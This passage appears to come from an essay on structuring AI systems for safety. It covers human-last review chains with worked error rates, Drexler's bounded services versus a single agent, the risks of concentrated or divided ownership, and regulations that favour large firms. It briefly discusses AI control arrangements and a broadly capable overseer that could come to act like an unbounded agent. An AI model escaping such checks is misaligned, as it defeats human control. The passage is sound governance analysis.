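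Keeping a person in charge of the final decision is another kind of separation, and it may add few errors. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which each member of a chain can correct an error or introduce a new one. The member with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should go last. Suppose 30 per cent of drafts are wrong. A lawyer corrects 60 per cent of errors and spoils 2 per cent of correct drafts, while an AI checker corrects 80 per cent and spoils 10 per cent. With the lawyer last, 7 per cent of contracts end up wrong, against 11 per cent with the checker last. If a better checker spoils only 2 per cent, it should go last, but putting the lawyer last raises the share of wrong contracts only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent. A company might well accept those extra errors to keep a person in control.

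Ngo doubted that the more ambitious version would stay competitive. Powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can match a single agent. Something also has to assign the work, and a system that does this for large projects needs broad knowledge and long plans. If its owner tells it to maximise shareholder value, it starts to resemble the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide this overseer into bounded services as well, in which case they disagree about how much performance the system would lose. Ngo agreed that systems of services were significantly less likely to cause a catastrophe.

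Separate agents and separate owners also protect against different dangers. One government could own a thousand services that check each other's work and still have far too much power, which was Shah's main worry. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig likewise warn that centralising the economy can centralise politics. But ten competing companies could all rent copies of the same model and share its faults. Dividing ownership can also make it harder to trace the accountability that Hydari and Muzaffar describe, since one company may run the orchestrator, another do the work and a third use the result.

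Governments that want to keep ownership divided could begin by changing the rules that favour large companies. Hanson listed several, including taxes on exchanges between companies but not within them, and the fixed costs of complying with regulation. Safety rules can also favour large companies. A mandatory audit costing each supplier of AI services $1 million a year would add $100 per customer for a supplier with 10,000 customers, but $10,000 per customer for one with 100.
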